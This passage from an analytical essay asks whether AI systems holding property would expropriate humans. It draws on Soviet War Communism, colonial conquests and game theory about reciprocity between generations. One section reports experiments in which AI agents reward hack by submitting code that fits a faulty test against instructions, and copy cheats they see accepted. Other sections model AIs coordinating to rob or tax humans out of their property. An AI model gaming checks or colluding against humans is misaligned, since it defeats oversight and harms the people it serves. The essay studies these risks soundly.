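Assadi's real-world example of mass expropriation is Russia after the 1917 revolution. Under War Communism, the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation, requisitioned grain from peasants, banned private trade and moved toward abolishing money. On AXRP, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and urban wages by about two thirds.

The output figures are well supported. *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich, 2012) gives estimates for each sector of the economy within the Soviet Union's interwar borders.

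| Percent of 1913 level | 1917 | 1918 | 1919 | 1920 | 1921 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 80 | 61 | 53 | 50 | 45 |
| Large-scale industry | 73 | 31 | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| Small-scale industry | 78 | 74 | 49 | 44 | 49 |
| National income per head | 77 | 47 | 41 | 41 | 37 |

Large-scale industry had already lost about a quarter of its output by 1917, after three years of world war. Over the next three years, output fell 77% from its 1917 level. Money wages sank to 4% of their real prewar value, but this figure is harder to interpret because factories were by then paying workers in goods, and workers survived by barter.

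It is less certain how much of the collapse came from expropriation, because Russia was also fighting a civil war. Harrison and Markevich think the Bolsheviks' confrontational policies, including widespread confiscation, were likely the first cause. Output fell fastest before the fighting was at its worst, and it did not recover when the fighting stopped. Between 1917 and 1919, the area peasants sowed shrank by a fifth in provinces with fighting, but also by 12% in provinces without any. Large-scale industry, which the state took over in June 1918, lost more than half its output that year. Small workshops, which the state did not finish taking over until November 1920, lost very little in 1918, though their output fell by a third in 1919. Harrison and Markevich add that there is still no definitive study of the subject.

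Russia is therefore good evidence that taking from people who produce things can ruin an economy. But humans living on rents and dividends would not be producers, and Filan's objection was that their property rights do little to keep production going. The closest Russian equivalents were the aristocracy and the church, whose land the Bolsheviks targeted first. Peasant communities ended up with much of that land, which won the Bolsheviks some loyalty. The great damage to farming came later, when the state took the peasants' surplus grain and gave little or nothing in return, so they had no reason to grow more than they needed. If the Bolsheviks had stopped at the landlords, the economic case against expropriation would look much weaker.

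The Bolsheviks did not stop after the first confiscations. The order of events fits the precedent argument better than the output figures do. The state took the banks in January 1918, began requisitioning grain in early summer, took large industry in June, and by late 1920 owned workshops with one or two workers. Peasants who had gained from the first round were among the victims within months. The government gave up War Communism in 1921, but later Soviet leaders remembered it as a time of heroic achievement. Harrison and Markevich write that Stalin, who had organized grain collections in the civil war, consciously returned to confiscating peasants' surplus food a few years later. This is close to what Hanson predicted, since people who have confiscated property once know how to do it again.

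The sequence doesn't prove that the first taking caused the later ones. The same party ordered all of them, and its beliefs might have led it to seize the grain even if it had spared the landlords. Lenin recommended harsh central control in the spring of 1918, when he thought the civil war was already over. The case also counts against the idea that fear of precedent restrains people in practice. If the peasants foresaw that the state might take from them next, they took the land anyway. Assadi's argument works only if AIs see further ahead than the peasants did, which they might.

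Takers can also overestimate the gain. The Bolsheviks expected the banks to hold large private assets they could use immediately, but the wealth they confiscated did little to relieve their shortage of revenue or foreign currency. AIs that seized company shares might do better, particularly if they already ran the companies.

### Do AI agents copy one another's violations?

Experiments with current AI agents give some direct evidence that one agent's success in breaking a rule can lead others to break it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were instructed not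 to tamper with the tests or write code to fit them, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Others worked in teams and could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted, with each piece marked accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

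One accepted cheat produced most of the effect, but the size of the effect varied between models. In gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model Vaid used for most of the experiments, one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96%. Cheating rose from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

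The cheat may have spread because acceptance looked like permission, or because agents learned a working method from the record. Vaid found signs of both. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%, which suggests that approval mattered. But in another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. By analogy, punishing the first robbers might not stop others from learning how they did it.

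Objections also worked much better before the violation had succeeded, which fits the worry about chain reactions. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not show the cheat as accepted, and 82% cheated if it did.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the unlabeled work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

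Similar things may happen outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes undesired behavior that seems to have spread among a swarm of agents through a message board. It cautions that how strongly the behavior spread is unclear. The agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to influence.

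Copying a cheat is very different from expropriation. In Vaid's experiments, cheating took nothing from anyone, and an agent could cheat without first persuading a majority to help. The agents also owned nothing that imitators might later take from them. The experiments therefore support only the first half of the precedent argument, that a visible success makes similar acts more likely. They don't test whether an AI would foresee this and hold back to protect itself. The percentages also can't be used as values of *p*₀ and *p*₁ in the model, because they measure how often agents break a rule about software tests, not how often agents become victims.

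The results on new tasks are the most relevant to the argument, because the next victims of an expropriation would be a different group from the first. In one experiment, agents started a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Among those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, where no one had marked the cheats as accepted, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. A violation that spread quickly within one problem carried over strongly to another only when the same agent continued and had seen the cheat accepted. An AI relying on the precedent argument to protect its savings would need the lesson to carry over further, from humans to AIs and from one generation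 to the next.

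## Whether AI could draw a line that leaves only humans unprotected

An AI that robs humans risks its own savings only if others later see it as similar to the humans it robbed. If everyone understood that AIs may rob humans but never one another, the robbers would have nothing to fear from the precedent.

Grace thinks law might protect humans, but raised a problem with the idea. If one obvious boundary separates the victims from everyone else, and society has no other boundary as clear, looting the victims may look like a special case and a natural place to stop. The boundary also makes the first looting easier, because plotters have little secret recruiting to do if each agent already expects everyone on its side to join.

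Even modest doubts about similarity could change which AIs refuse to rob humans. In the earlier example with three kinds of AI, an AI would refuse if the robbery raised its own risk by more than 12.5 percentage points. The rise was 14 points for the middling systems and 24 for the weak ones. Those figures are based on the assumption that later robbers would see obsolete AIs as similar to humans. If there is only a chance *s* that they will, and the robbery otherwise sets no precedent, the expected rises are 14*s* and 24*s* points. The middling systems then join the robbery once *s* falls below about 89%, and the weak systems join once it falls below about 52%.

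### The farmer and the hen

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that AIs would see taking from humans as similar to taking from each other. People who see a man take eggs from a hen in his barn don't conclude that he is a thief, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to be just as untroubled when one of them takes from humans. Two AIs could promise to leave each other's things alone without agreeing that humans own most of the Earth. Humans never respected the property of dodos, and until fairly recently they often ignored the property of other human cultures.

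Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose founding laws give most of the property to mice and require the human residents to obey the mice's decisions. They predict that the residents would end up with almost all the power despite the laws. This comparison is most worrying for the early years, when humans still own most things and AIs have the most to gain by taking them. If the mice owned only one small field, the residents would have much less reason to change the laws.

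A farmer can take a hen's eggs without fearing the same treatment, because farmers never become hens. AIs that expect stronger successors can't be as sure of their position. To rob humans safely, they would need to be confident that stronger AIs would keep the same line between protected and unprotected, and that they themselves would stay on the protected side.

People who expect AI to surpass humans are already in a similar position toward animals. On AXRP, Filan pointed out that they could refuse to kill pigs for fear that killing them would set an example for AIs to kill humans. Yet Filan thought that most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarians. Assadi answered that the idea has never occurred to most people, whereas AIs running an economy could hardly avoid thinking about their successors. He said that perhaps he should become vegetarian again because of the argument.

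Assadi also argued that animals have never taken part in a norm against killing, since they kill one another and sometimes kill humans. Filan objected that the precedent argument doesn't depend on what the victims do in return. In that argument, an AI spares humans because it fears stronger AIs, whether or not humans have spared it. Filan is right, but taking part may matter for another reason. If AIs held shares under the same law as humans, taking a human's shares would break a rule that other owners rely on, whereas killing a pig breaks no such rule because no one's savings depend on a rule that protects pigs.

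The example of pigs is still evidence against the precedent argument, because most people who understand the danger have not changed what they eat. The evidence is weak, though, since one person's diet has almost no effect on what future AIs will do.

### Lines based on what an owner can do

Filan's line between those who produce something and those who don't fails for the reason Assadi gave, which is that working AIs will one day stop producing and will have savings to lose. A reader commenting on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) mentioned a related division, between laborers and property owners, which has already caused plenty of political conflict. That line would threaten any AI with savings, even one that still had a job.

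AIs might instead protect only those who can coordinate as well as AIs do. Filan suggested that AIs could come to see humans as humans see ants. Assadi replied, using an example from Grace, that people don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer. If they could, people would hire them to clean the insides of pipes. People might even offer mosquitoes artificial blood to stop biting. Humans can understand offers, so AIs could trade with them.

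Filan thought that AIs might develop institutions as far beyond human understanding as the joint-stock company is beyond an ant's. Assadi replied that this already happens among humans. A man selling ice cream on the beach may never understand Amazon's corporate structure or internal software, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart. He only needs to understand the kind of trade he takes part in, as long as he and Amazon started out in the same property system.

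Filan accepted this as evidence that few advances in coordination are leaps comparable to language, but not that no such leaps remain. It would be a strange coincidence if humans had already made all of them, or if exactly one were left. If several remain, AIs that have made the next one can expect later AIs to make another and leave them unprotected too. Some AIs may also do useful work without ever making the leap, and they would immediately see that the line endangers them. A line based on coordination would therefore seem safe only to AIs that have made the last leap or believe they have.

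In Yudkowsky and Soares's more specific version, two AIs may be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty, or jointly build a third AI that both trust. Humans couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. Assadi doubts that such methods would remove every obstacle to cooperation, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and one party could hide a back door in the jointly built AI. A less sophisticated party might also be unable to check the design.

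That last difficulty could later affect old AIs too. A new AI could probably inspect an old one far more easily than the old one could inspect it. If protection required the ability to check a stronger agent's mind, each generation would lose it as its successors became harder to understand. A rule that required only a readable mind might protect old AIs indefinitely, so they could exclude humans with less risk to themselves, at least until someone found a way to read human brains equally well.

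Even if AIs could make a perfectly binding agreement to rob humans and never one another, successors that don't exist yet couldn't sign it. The AIs would have to build every successor so that it keeps the agreement, which would require solving the alignment problem.

### A line between AI and everything else

No later AI will cross a line that protects all AIs and nobody else. Assadi replies that this isn't an obvious place to divide the world. Most natural divisions between groups don't lead to war, and most wars don't aim at extermination. Current AIs don't have a particularly alien culture, and future coalitions may include both humans and AIs. This gives some reason to think that AIs and humans won't go to war with each other, but AIs could still quietly agree that they may rob humans, without hating them or fighting a war of extermination.

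A better reply is that the robbers can't choose what their successors will learn from the robbery. They may say that the rule protects all AIs, but stronger AIs will later decide what counts as their own kind. To those AIs, an early system trained on human writing might seem closer to humans than to themselves. Assadi describes Martin Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor who at first supported Hitler and had no objection to discrimination against Jews, as he understood the term. He turned against the regime only when it drew the line somewhere he had not expected and targeted Christians with Jewish ancestors, including some in his own congregation.

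That story doesn't show that a boundary will keep moving until it reaches everybody. An AI that closely resembled its successors might still feel safe, while the AIs most like humans would have the most to worry about. In Vaid's large networks of agents, cheating did not carry over to a new problem, which also suggests that a bad example can stay confined to the original case.

| What would earn protection | Which AIs would later lose it | Could an AI rob humans safely under this rule? |
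|---|---|---|
| Producing something | Every generation that becomes obsolete | No, if it expects to become obsolete |
| Mastering the most advanced coordination | Every generation before the last leap | Only after the last leap |
| Being able to check a stronger agent's mind | Probably every generation but the newest | Only if it has no successors |
| Having a readable mind | Perhaps none | Perhaps |
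| Being an AI | None, if the meaning of "AI" stays fixed | Yes, if successors keep the rule |

AIs could also base protection on conduct. On AXRP, Assadi said he would be much less optimistic about a world where humans were committing terrorism against AIs. An AI that was sure it would behave well could support a rule that denied protection to violent groups without endangering itself. Humans would therefore weaken their own protection by attacking AIs.

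A strong resemblance between humans and obsolete AIs could also make honoring humans require more resources, because the obsolete AIs could expect the same treatment. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined humans begging a future GPT-100 to spare the Earth. GPT-100 refuses, partly because GPT-99 and every version before it would then want an Earth too.

The size of this problem depends on economic growth. Suppose each generation keeps property worth 1% of the economy at the time its successor overtakes it, and this property never grows. If the economy never grew either, the claims of a hundred generations would take up all of it. If the economy grew tenfold during each generation's time in power, the claims of all earlier generations would total only about 0.11% of it by the end of that time.

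One reply to the imagined refusal was that humans are special because they started the process. An AI could honor only its founders and avoid the burden of honoring every later generation. But this would set no precedent that protected the AI itself, so it would need some other reason to honor them.

### Conquest as a test

Assadi argues that when technologically stronger groups have met weaker ones, they have rarely taken all their property. After the conquest of Mexico, the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land. The rulers of Hyderabad kept their land throughout British rule in India and lost it only in 1948, after the British had left. Assadi also recounts how an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded the Mongols to tax the Chinese they had conquered instead of killing them and turning the country into pasture.

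In most of these cases, though, the conquerors had some use for the people they conquered. Local nobles made a country easier to govern, and farmers paid taxes. Obsolete humans could do neither. Yudkowsky's essay gives a contrasting example, Native Americans, whose labor was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on. The best comparisons for obsolete humans are therefore conquests in which the stronger side mainly wanted land.

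India provides some evidence of a precedent effect. In 1856 the British annexed Awadh, whose rulers had long been their allies, and resentment over this contributed to the rebellion of 1857. In 1858 Queen Victoria promised to respect the treaties with the other Indian princes and to seek no more territory. The annexation had alarmed other allies, and reassuring them became worth more to the British than taking more land. But these princes still had soldiers, revenue and influence to offer.

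The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi. President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which would let them live on perhaps a tenth of their land, and to sell the rest, partly under coercion. The Cherokees adopted the new farming methods and a government similar to the American one. White settlers moved onto their land anyway, and under Andrew Jackson the federal government abandoned its agreements and turned to a policy of removal. Assadi thinks this was irrational even on selfish grounds, because other tribes learned not to trust American offers, which made the later wars worse. He thinks the government should have stopped the settlers.

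The Cherokees had some protection under American law. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the removal went ahead. The removal seems to have done little to make white settlers' own titles less secure. Other tribes, who were on the same side of the line as the Cherokees, had the most to fear from the precedent. They made the United States suffer for its broken promises, but not enough to stop it from taking most of their land. In 1871, Congress stopped new treaties with tribes. AIs that had already robbed all humans might not suffer even that much, because no similar group would be left to distrust them.

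Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible example of a total expropriation that clearly benefited the expropriators. Rising seas had cut the island off about 12,000 years earlier, and its small population had gradually lost many technologies, though scholars dispute how many. After a brief and brutal war in the early nineteenth century, the British moved the few survivors to a penal settlement on another island. Assadi says that the Tasmanians had no authorities the British could negotiate with, and that the two groups had never shared a system of property.

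The survivors gave a different account. In 1846 a group of them petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had not been taken prisoner but had given up their country under an agreement with the governor. If so, negotiation was possible, but the Tasmanians had no way to enforce the agreement. Assadi's statement that they are basically extinct is also contentious, since many thousands of people in Tasmania today identify as Aboriginal.

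In both America and Tasmania, the settlers drew a sharp line between themselves and the people they robbed, and they didn't lose confidence in one another's property. This supports the objection. But the settlers had no reason to expect that a far stronger people would soon arrive and treat them the same way, so these cases don't show what owners would do if they expected to become the weaker party themselves.

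Filan noted that AIs will eventually be at least as far ahead of humans as the British were of the Tasmanians. Assadi agreed, but expects humans and AIs to have shared a system of property for a very long time by then.

### Taking only a part

AIs could take some human property without taking all of it. Assadi accepted on AXRP that Jefferson's policy, unlike Jackson's, was economically rational, though he did not call it just. He expects future wars and revolutions in which some people lose property, and said that humans might get less than they were owed but still have something. He put the risk of outcomes such as extinction or slavery at roughly 5 to 10% if AIs receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He gave no figure for smaller losses.

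Taking less doesn't in itself reduce the fear of precedent. If AIs take a tenth of what humans own and expect later AIs to take a tenth of their own property, the gain and the possible loss shrink by the same proportion, so the rise in risk needed to deter them stays the same. But humans who could keep most of their property would have less reason to fight, and investment might continue. If the taking looked like an ordinary tax, few observers would regard it as robbery.

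A tax could dispossess humans without mentioning them. Suppose a city taxes land at its full market rent, and a data center company would pay 50 units a year to rent the land under someone's home. The homeowner then owes an annual tax of 50 units. If the owner's investments bring in only 40, the owner eventually has to leave, and can't sell the land for much because the buyer would owe the same tax.

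Obsolete AIs living on savings would have some reason to oppose this tax, since they would owe it on the ground under their computers. But they could move to cheaper premises, run more slowly or shut down for a few years, while humans need food, air and living space every day. A tax on farmland or breathable air would be even worse for humans, because AIs would pay very little of it. Such a tax draws the line between AIs and humans in practice, even if the law treats every owner alike.

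Growth would give humans some protection, because those who owned shares across the whole economy might see their income rise faster than their taxes. That protection depends on the shares keeping their claim to future profits. If companies gave others new shares equal to 5% of the existing total each year, a human who received none would have about 38% of their original stake after 20 years. AIs with old shareholdings would lose in the same proportion, so they would have more reason to resist this dilution than to resist a tax on air.

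Honoring humans requires leaving them enough to live on, so it allows some taxes and even some confiscation that breaks no agreement. But a series of small takings could leave humans with too little, without any single taking alarming the AIs that might have objected.

### What blurs or sharpens the boundary

Grace advised against giving humans and AIs different laws or separate legal systems, because this would mark exactly where protection could stop. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the basic private-law rights that corporations, which aren't human either, already have. If the same courts enforced human and AI claims under the same rules, AIs that wanted to cancel human claims would have to make an explicit exception. The Cherokee removal shows that a government can make such an exception, even against a court's ruling, when enough powerful people want what the excluded group has.

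Assadi would give property rights only to AIs whose goals are fairly consistent across situations. This also draws a line, but it puts humans and advanced AIs on the same side. Denying rights to every AI would do more to set the two groups against each other. Assadi notes that slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate killing of free people, as when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French in Haiti in 1804.

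Mixed ownership would make the boundary harder to use. If humans and AIs held shares in the same companies and funds, robbers couldn't just seize the factories humans owned. They would have to separate the owners one by one, which would be easy if the share register recorded who was human and harder if AI trustees held property for mixed groups of clients. Some forms of shared ownership could have the opposite effect. Assadi suggested that companies might keep a stake of less than 100% in the AIs they create. An AI that had to hand over part of its wages to human shareholders would have a particular reason to want those claims abolished.

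A wide range of minds would also make it harder to leave only humans unprotected. Grace hoped for many different robots and mixtures of robot and human. The reader who mentioned laborers and owners also expected AIs to vary greatly in ability, because companies will save money by using models that are only as intelligent as a job requires. Any line based on intelligence would then exclude many AIs along with humans. Emulations and people with artificial parts in their brains would blur the line between AI and human, though robbers could still single out people who were entirely biological.

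The boundary would be sharpest if AIs became powerful very suddenly. How quickly AI might improve its own software depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. If *r* is above 1, progress could keep accelerating. Assadi thinks past data make an *r* above 1 about as likely as not, but he puts the chance of sustained acceleration at only 5 to 10%, because the AIs would have a fixed supply of chips and would have to produce all their own data. Otherwise, he expects AIs to remain better than humans at some tasks and worse at others for a while. During that time, they would work alongside humans and build up savings under the same property law.

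## Reciprocity along a chain of generations

AIs that establish a lasting distinction between humans and AIs have little to fear from precedent, but their successors could still judge them by how they treated humans and treat them the same way. The successors would need a reason to do this, since they may not care about humans at all.

### Gratitude and indirect reciprocity

One hope is that AIs will repay humans for creating them. That would be direct reciprocity, in which someone returns a favor to whoever did it. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024) contrasts this with indirect reciprocity, in which people respond to how the other party treated third parties, and generalized reciprocity, in which they respond to how others in general have treated them.

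Obsolete humans have no favors left to offer, so only a grateful AI would repay them. Generalized reciprocity also depends on temperament, because an AI that people had treated well would need some inclination to pass the kindness on. Indirect reciprocity can restrain an AI that has neither gratitude nor kindness, because the reward comes from a third party, the next generation. Each generation honors its predecessor if that predecessor honored the generation before it, and otherwise takes the predecessor's property. The essay *Why we need future generations* calls a later generation's debt to an earlier one "ascending indirect reciprocity."

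*Mutual advantage contractarianism and future generations* (1999) uses a family example to show how people who never meet can hold each other to a bargain. In the example, your daughter will pay for your care in old age only if you set aside £10,000 for your nephew. If the care would cost you more than £10,000, you lose money by spending the £10,000 instead of saving it. So your nephew can in a sense punish you, even if the two of you are never alive at the same time.

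### The generations game

Economists have studied such chains for half a century. Hammond (1975) argued in *Charity* that selfish people could keep giving to those who will never repay them, because each giver hopes to receive later. Crémer (1986) applied the idea to organizations that outlast their members. Members who are about to leave have no reason to work hard, but younger ones do, because their colleagues would stop working too if they slacked. *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) proved that players with limited lives can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome if they live long enough and overlap for long enough.

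In the simplest version, each generation is first strong and then weak. While strong, it can either honor its predecessor, giving up *c*, or take the predecessor's property. Once it is weak, its successor's restraint is worth *b* to it. Let *q* be the chance that a successor comes, and let *d* be the weight a strong generation gives to what happens when it is weak (in the first section, *d* stood for a reduction in risk).

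The generations follow a rule in which humans start in good standing, and each later generation keeps its good standing unless it robs a predecessor in good standing. Each generation honors a predecessor in good standing and robs one that has lost it.

An AI that honors humans under this rule pays *c* and can expect *q* × *d* × *b* in return. An AI that robs them saves *c*, but its successor will rob it. If no successor comes, the AI keeps everything whatever it did, so that case doesn't affect the choice. Honoring is therefore stable when

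*q* × *d* × *b* ≥ *c*.

Suppose *c* is 1, *b* is 5 and *d* is 0.5.

| Chance of a successor, *q* | Expected return from honoring | Return minus cost | Does honoring pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | No |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | Just breaks even |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Yes |

As in the argument from precedent, making *b* larger than *c* is reasonable if AIs own most things by then. The result also depends on how patient the AI is. If it gave its weak period a weight of only 0.1, honoring would not be worthwhile even if a successor were certain to come.

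The successors have a selfish reason to carry out the threat, even if none of them cares what happened to the humans. An AI that punishes a disgraced predecessor by robbing it saves *c* and keeps its own good standing. An AI spares a predecessor in good standing because it wants its own successor to spare it.

The same selfishness also supports a much worse outcome. If every generation expects its successor to rob it whatever it does, a generation that honors its predecessor loses *c* and gets nothing back, so none does. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin et al., 2026) proves the corresponding results for a game in which agents meet in random pairs, never meet the same partner twice, and take turns at giving and receiving. With a public record of everyone's acts and no known end, giving can last if *d* is at least *c*/*b*, which is the condition above with *q* equal to 1, but universal refusal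 is also an equilibrium. A third possibility is that the chain starts with the first AI, so that AIs honor one another and nobody counts humans as a generation. The mathematics doesn't select among these three outcomes, so the first AI's choice depends on which one it expects later AIs to settle on.

Reciprocity would fail if the generations knew which of them would be last. The last generation would have no successor, so it would rob its predecessor no matter how that predecessor had behaved. The generation before it could foresee this and would have no reason to honor anyone either, and the same reasoning runs back to the first AI. Zhu and colleagues prove that a known end also removes all giving in their game, even when everybody can see everything.

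The chain can fail even if nobody knows which generation will be last. In the example, any generation that puts its chance of having a successor below 40% will rob its predecessor. If everyone knows that the sixth generation will put its chance that low, the fifth has no reason to honor the fourth, and the chain unravels just as it would if the sixth were certain to be the last. If generations only suspect that this might happen, their expected return falls, but not necessarily to zero.

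### What successors must know

In the game so far, successors always know what the AI did. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) cites a result from biology that helping only those with a good enough score is stable against simple free riders if the chance of knowing someone's score, multiplied by the benefit of help, exceeds what the helper gives up. In the generations game, the chance *k* that the successor knows the AI's record likewise multiplies the expected return. If *q* is 0.8, honoring is worthwhile only when *k* is at least one half.

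Successors also need to know why a generation acted as it did. Suppose the first AI robs humans and the second AI punishes it by taking its property. If the third AI punishes anyone who takes property, it will rob the second AI for enforcing the rule. The second AI would then do better to spare the first, and the first AI, foreseeing this, could rob humans safely. The rule therefore has to excuse those who justly refused to cooperate with a defector. Vallinder and Hughes note that when reputations can only be good or bad, eight kinds of rule can keep cooperation stable. All eight require people to refuse to cooperate with anyone who has a bad reputation, and none penalizes a person in good standing for doing so.

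*Intergroup cooperation and reputation for honesty in an OLG framework* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) includes this excuse in a model where each player meets one old partner when young and one young partner when old. A player gets a public stigma only for defecting against someone who cooperated. Some players are honest by nature and cooperate with anyone who has no stigma, while the rest cooperate when young only to protect their prospects in old age. Having more honest players usually increases cooperation, but can reduce it when the reward for betrayal is large enough. Erasing stigmas with some probability doesn't help. If these results carry over to AI, clearing the records of robbers would not increase cooperation between generations, and a reputation for honesty among successors would not always protect their predecessors.

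A generation may need a very long record to tell a just refusal from a robbery. Suppose each generation can see only the last three choices. The AI's successor will see the AI's choice and the two before it, but not the oldest choice the AI can see. The successor can't react to that oldest choice, so the AI's prospects don't depend on it and the AI has no reason to take it into account. This is true of every generation, so in effect each one reacts only to the last two choices. Repeating the argument reduces this to one choice and then to none. No generation's treatment then depends on what it did, so none honors its predecessors.

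Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, also found that if people have even slightly limited knowledge of the past, no equilibrium in which they choose definite actions can support transfers between generations in a classic economic model. Equilibria in which they choose partly at random can support the transfers, but not once people's preferences vary slightly and unpredictably. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, found that cooperation also fails in certain classes of games when newcomers see only recent history.

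A trusted public label could replace the long record. If everyone can see that the first AI is in bad standing, the third AI can excuse the second without knowing anything about humans. AIs might find such a label easier to maintain than people would, since they could store copies in many places. But the strongest generation would control most of the archives, and it would benefit from judging its predecessor to be in bad standing, because it would no longer have to honor it. Dees (2023), defending obligations between generations in *A Partnership for the Ages*, observes that anyone appointed to enforce a bargain on behalf of absent generations would have a conflict of interest, because the enforcer must live in the present. The only check on a corrupt judgment in the chain is possible review by a later generation, which will have the same conflict of interest.

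An agent with a good record might still betray others when a rare, very profitable chance arises. *Indirect Reciprocity, Golden Opportunities for Defection, and Inclusive Reputation* (2013) describes opportunists who cooperate until they get an unusually good chance to cheat. Their success can create more such chances and attract more opportunists, until cooperation breaks down. The paper's remedy is to let children inherit their parents' reputation. An AI that robbed humans would then pass its bad reputation on to the systems it built. That would matter to an AI that wanted those systems to carry on its goals, even if it didn't expect to survive.

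### Whether humans need a good record

The game assumes that humans start in good standing, but the mathematics doesn't require this. If later AIs regarded humans as defectors, the first AI could rob them and defend this as a justified refusal. It would still be protected itself, and humans would be the only unprotected generation. How much this matters depends on the rule that later AIs use.

| How later AIs judge the first AI | What the first AI would do if humans were in bad standing | Can the rule last? |
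|---|---|---|
| By whether it robbed its predecessor, with no excuses | Honor humans | No, because the rule also punishes those who punish robbers |
| It may honor or rob a predecessor in bad standing | Rob humans, because that is cheaper | Yes, if the other conditions hold |
| It must rob a predecessor in bad standing | Rob humans | Yes, if the other conditions hold |

The only rule that would protect humans regardless of what they had done is the one that can't last. This seems to be the most serious weakness of the argument from reciprocity, since an AI that wanted human property could cite plenty of evidence that humans had behaved badly.

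Under a narrow rule, a generation would be judged only by how it treated the one that held power before it. Humanity, as the first generation, would have nothing to answer for. Under a broader rule, a generation would be judged by how it treated any group at its mercy. Humans would have to answer for their treatment of farmed animals, the species they wiped out and the peoples they conquered. In their defense, they could point to pensions, the enforcement of wills and some efforts to protect wild animals. The steps that Anthropic has taken to preserve retired models might also count, though those models never held power.

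If an AI used the broader rule against humans, its own successors could apply the same rule to it and ask how it had treated weaker AIs and animals, as well as humans. If it had robbed humans for mistreating pigs and then mistreated pigs itself, its excuse would look weak. If humans treated animals better, their record would improve under the broader rule but not under the narrow one.

Another danger is that AIs might judge humanity collectively. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that under all the stable rules for group cooperation, members help when everyone in the group is in good standing and stop if even one member is not. Under a rule that strict, AIs would condemn humanity for the acts of very few people. They could judge individuals instead, but that would take more evidence and leave more to argue about.

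A doubtful record would not leave humans entirely without protection, because the AI can't be sure that its successor will accept the excuse. Let *e* be the chance that it does, and suppose the successor is sure to approve if the AI honors humans. Robbing them then puts only a fraction 1 − *e* of the AI's expected return at risk, and honoring still pays when

(1 − *e*) × *q* × *d* × *b* ≥ *c*.

With *q* at 0.8 and the other figures as before, the AI should honor humans unless it is more than 50% confident that the excuse will work. A successor that wants the AI's property has a motive to reject the excuse, which helps humans. But if successors reject good excuses as readily as bad ones, they may also rob AIs that did nothing wrong, in which case honoring humans brings no advantage.

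### The demonstration effect in families

The economists Donald Cox and Oded Stark proposed that a similar chain operates in families, where adults help their aging parents partly so that their own children will see it and later do the same. They call this the demonstration effect. If they are right, adults with children at home should help their parents more than similar adults without children. People who want care in old age would also have a reason to want grandchildren, because their adult children would then have someone to set an example for.

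Cox and Stark found American data that fitted the theory, including signs that parents helped their adult children with housing costs in a way that encouraged them to have children. Some later tests did not find the predicted pattern. Even favorable results are hard to interpret. Grandparents often look after small children, so families with children would see more of the grandparents even if the theory were wrong. Close families may also have more children and help their elders more.

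If the effect is real, it differs from the generations game because the children act from a learned habit or sense of duty, without having to consider what their own children will do to them. Such a chain could survive a known last generation, since the last children would still help. An AI could try something similar by giving its successors records of its good treatment of humans to learn from. But if Salib is right about learned goals, it could not be sure what lesson they would take from those records.

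### Generational experiments with language models

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether language models could develop indirect reciprocity over ten generations. The models they used are now well out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest. In each generation, twelve agents played twelve rounds, and no two agents met more than once. In each round, a donor chose how much of its resources to give up, and the recipient received twice that amount. The donor saw what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what the agent that received that gift had given before, and so on, up to three rounds back. The richest half then survived into the next generation, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors'.

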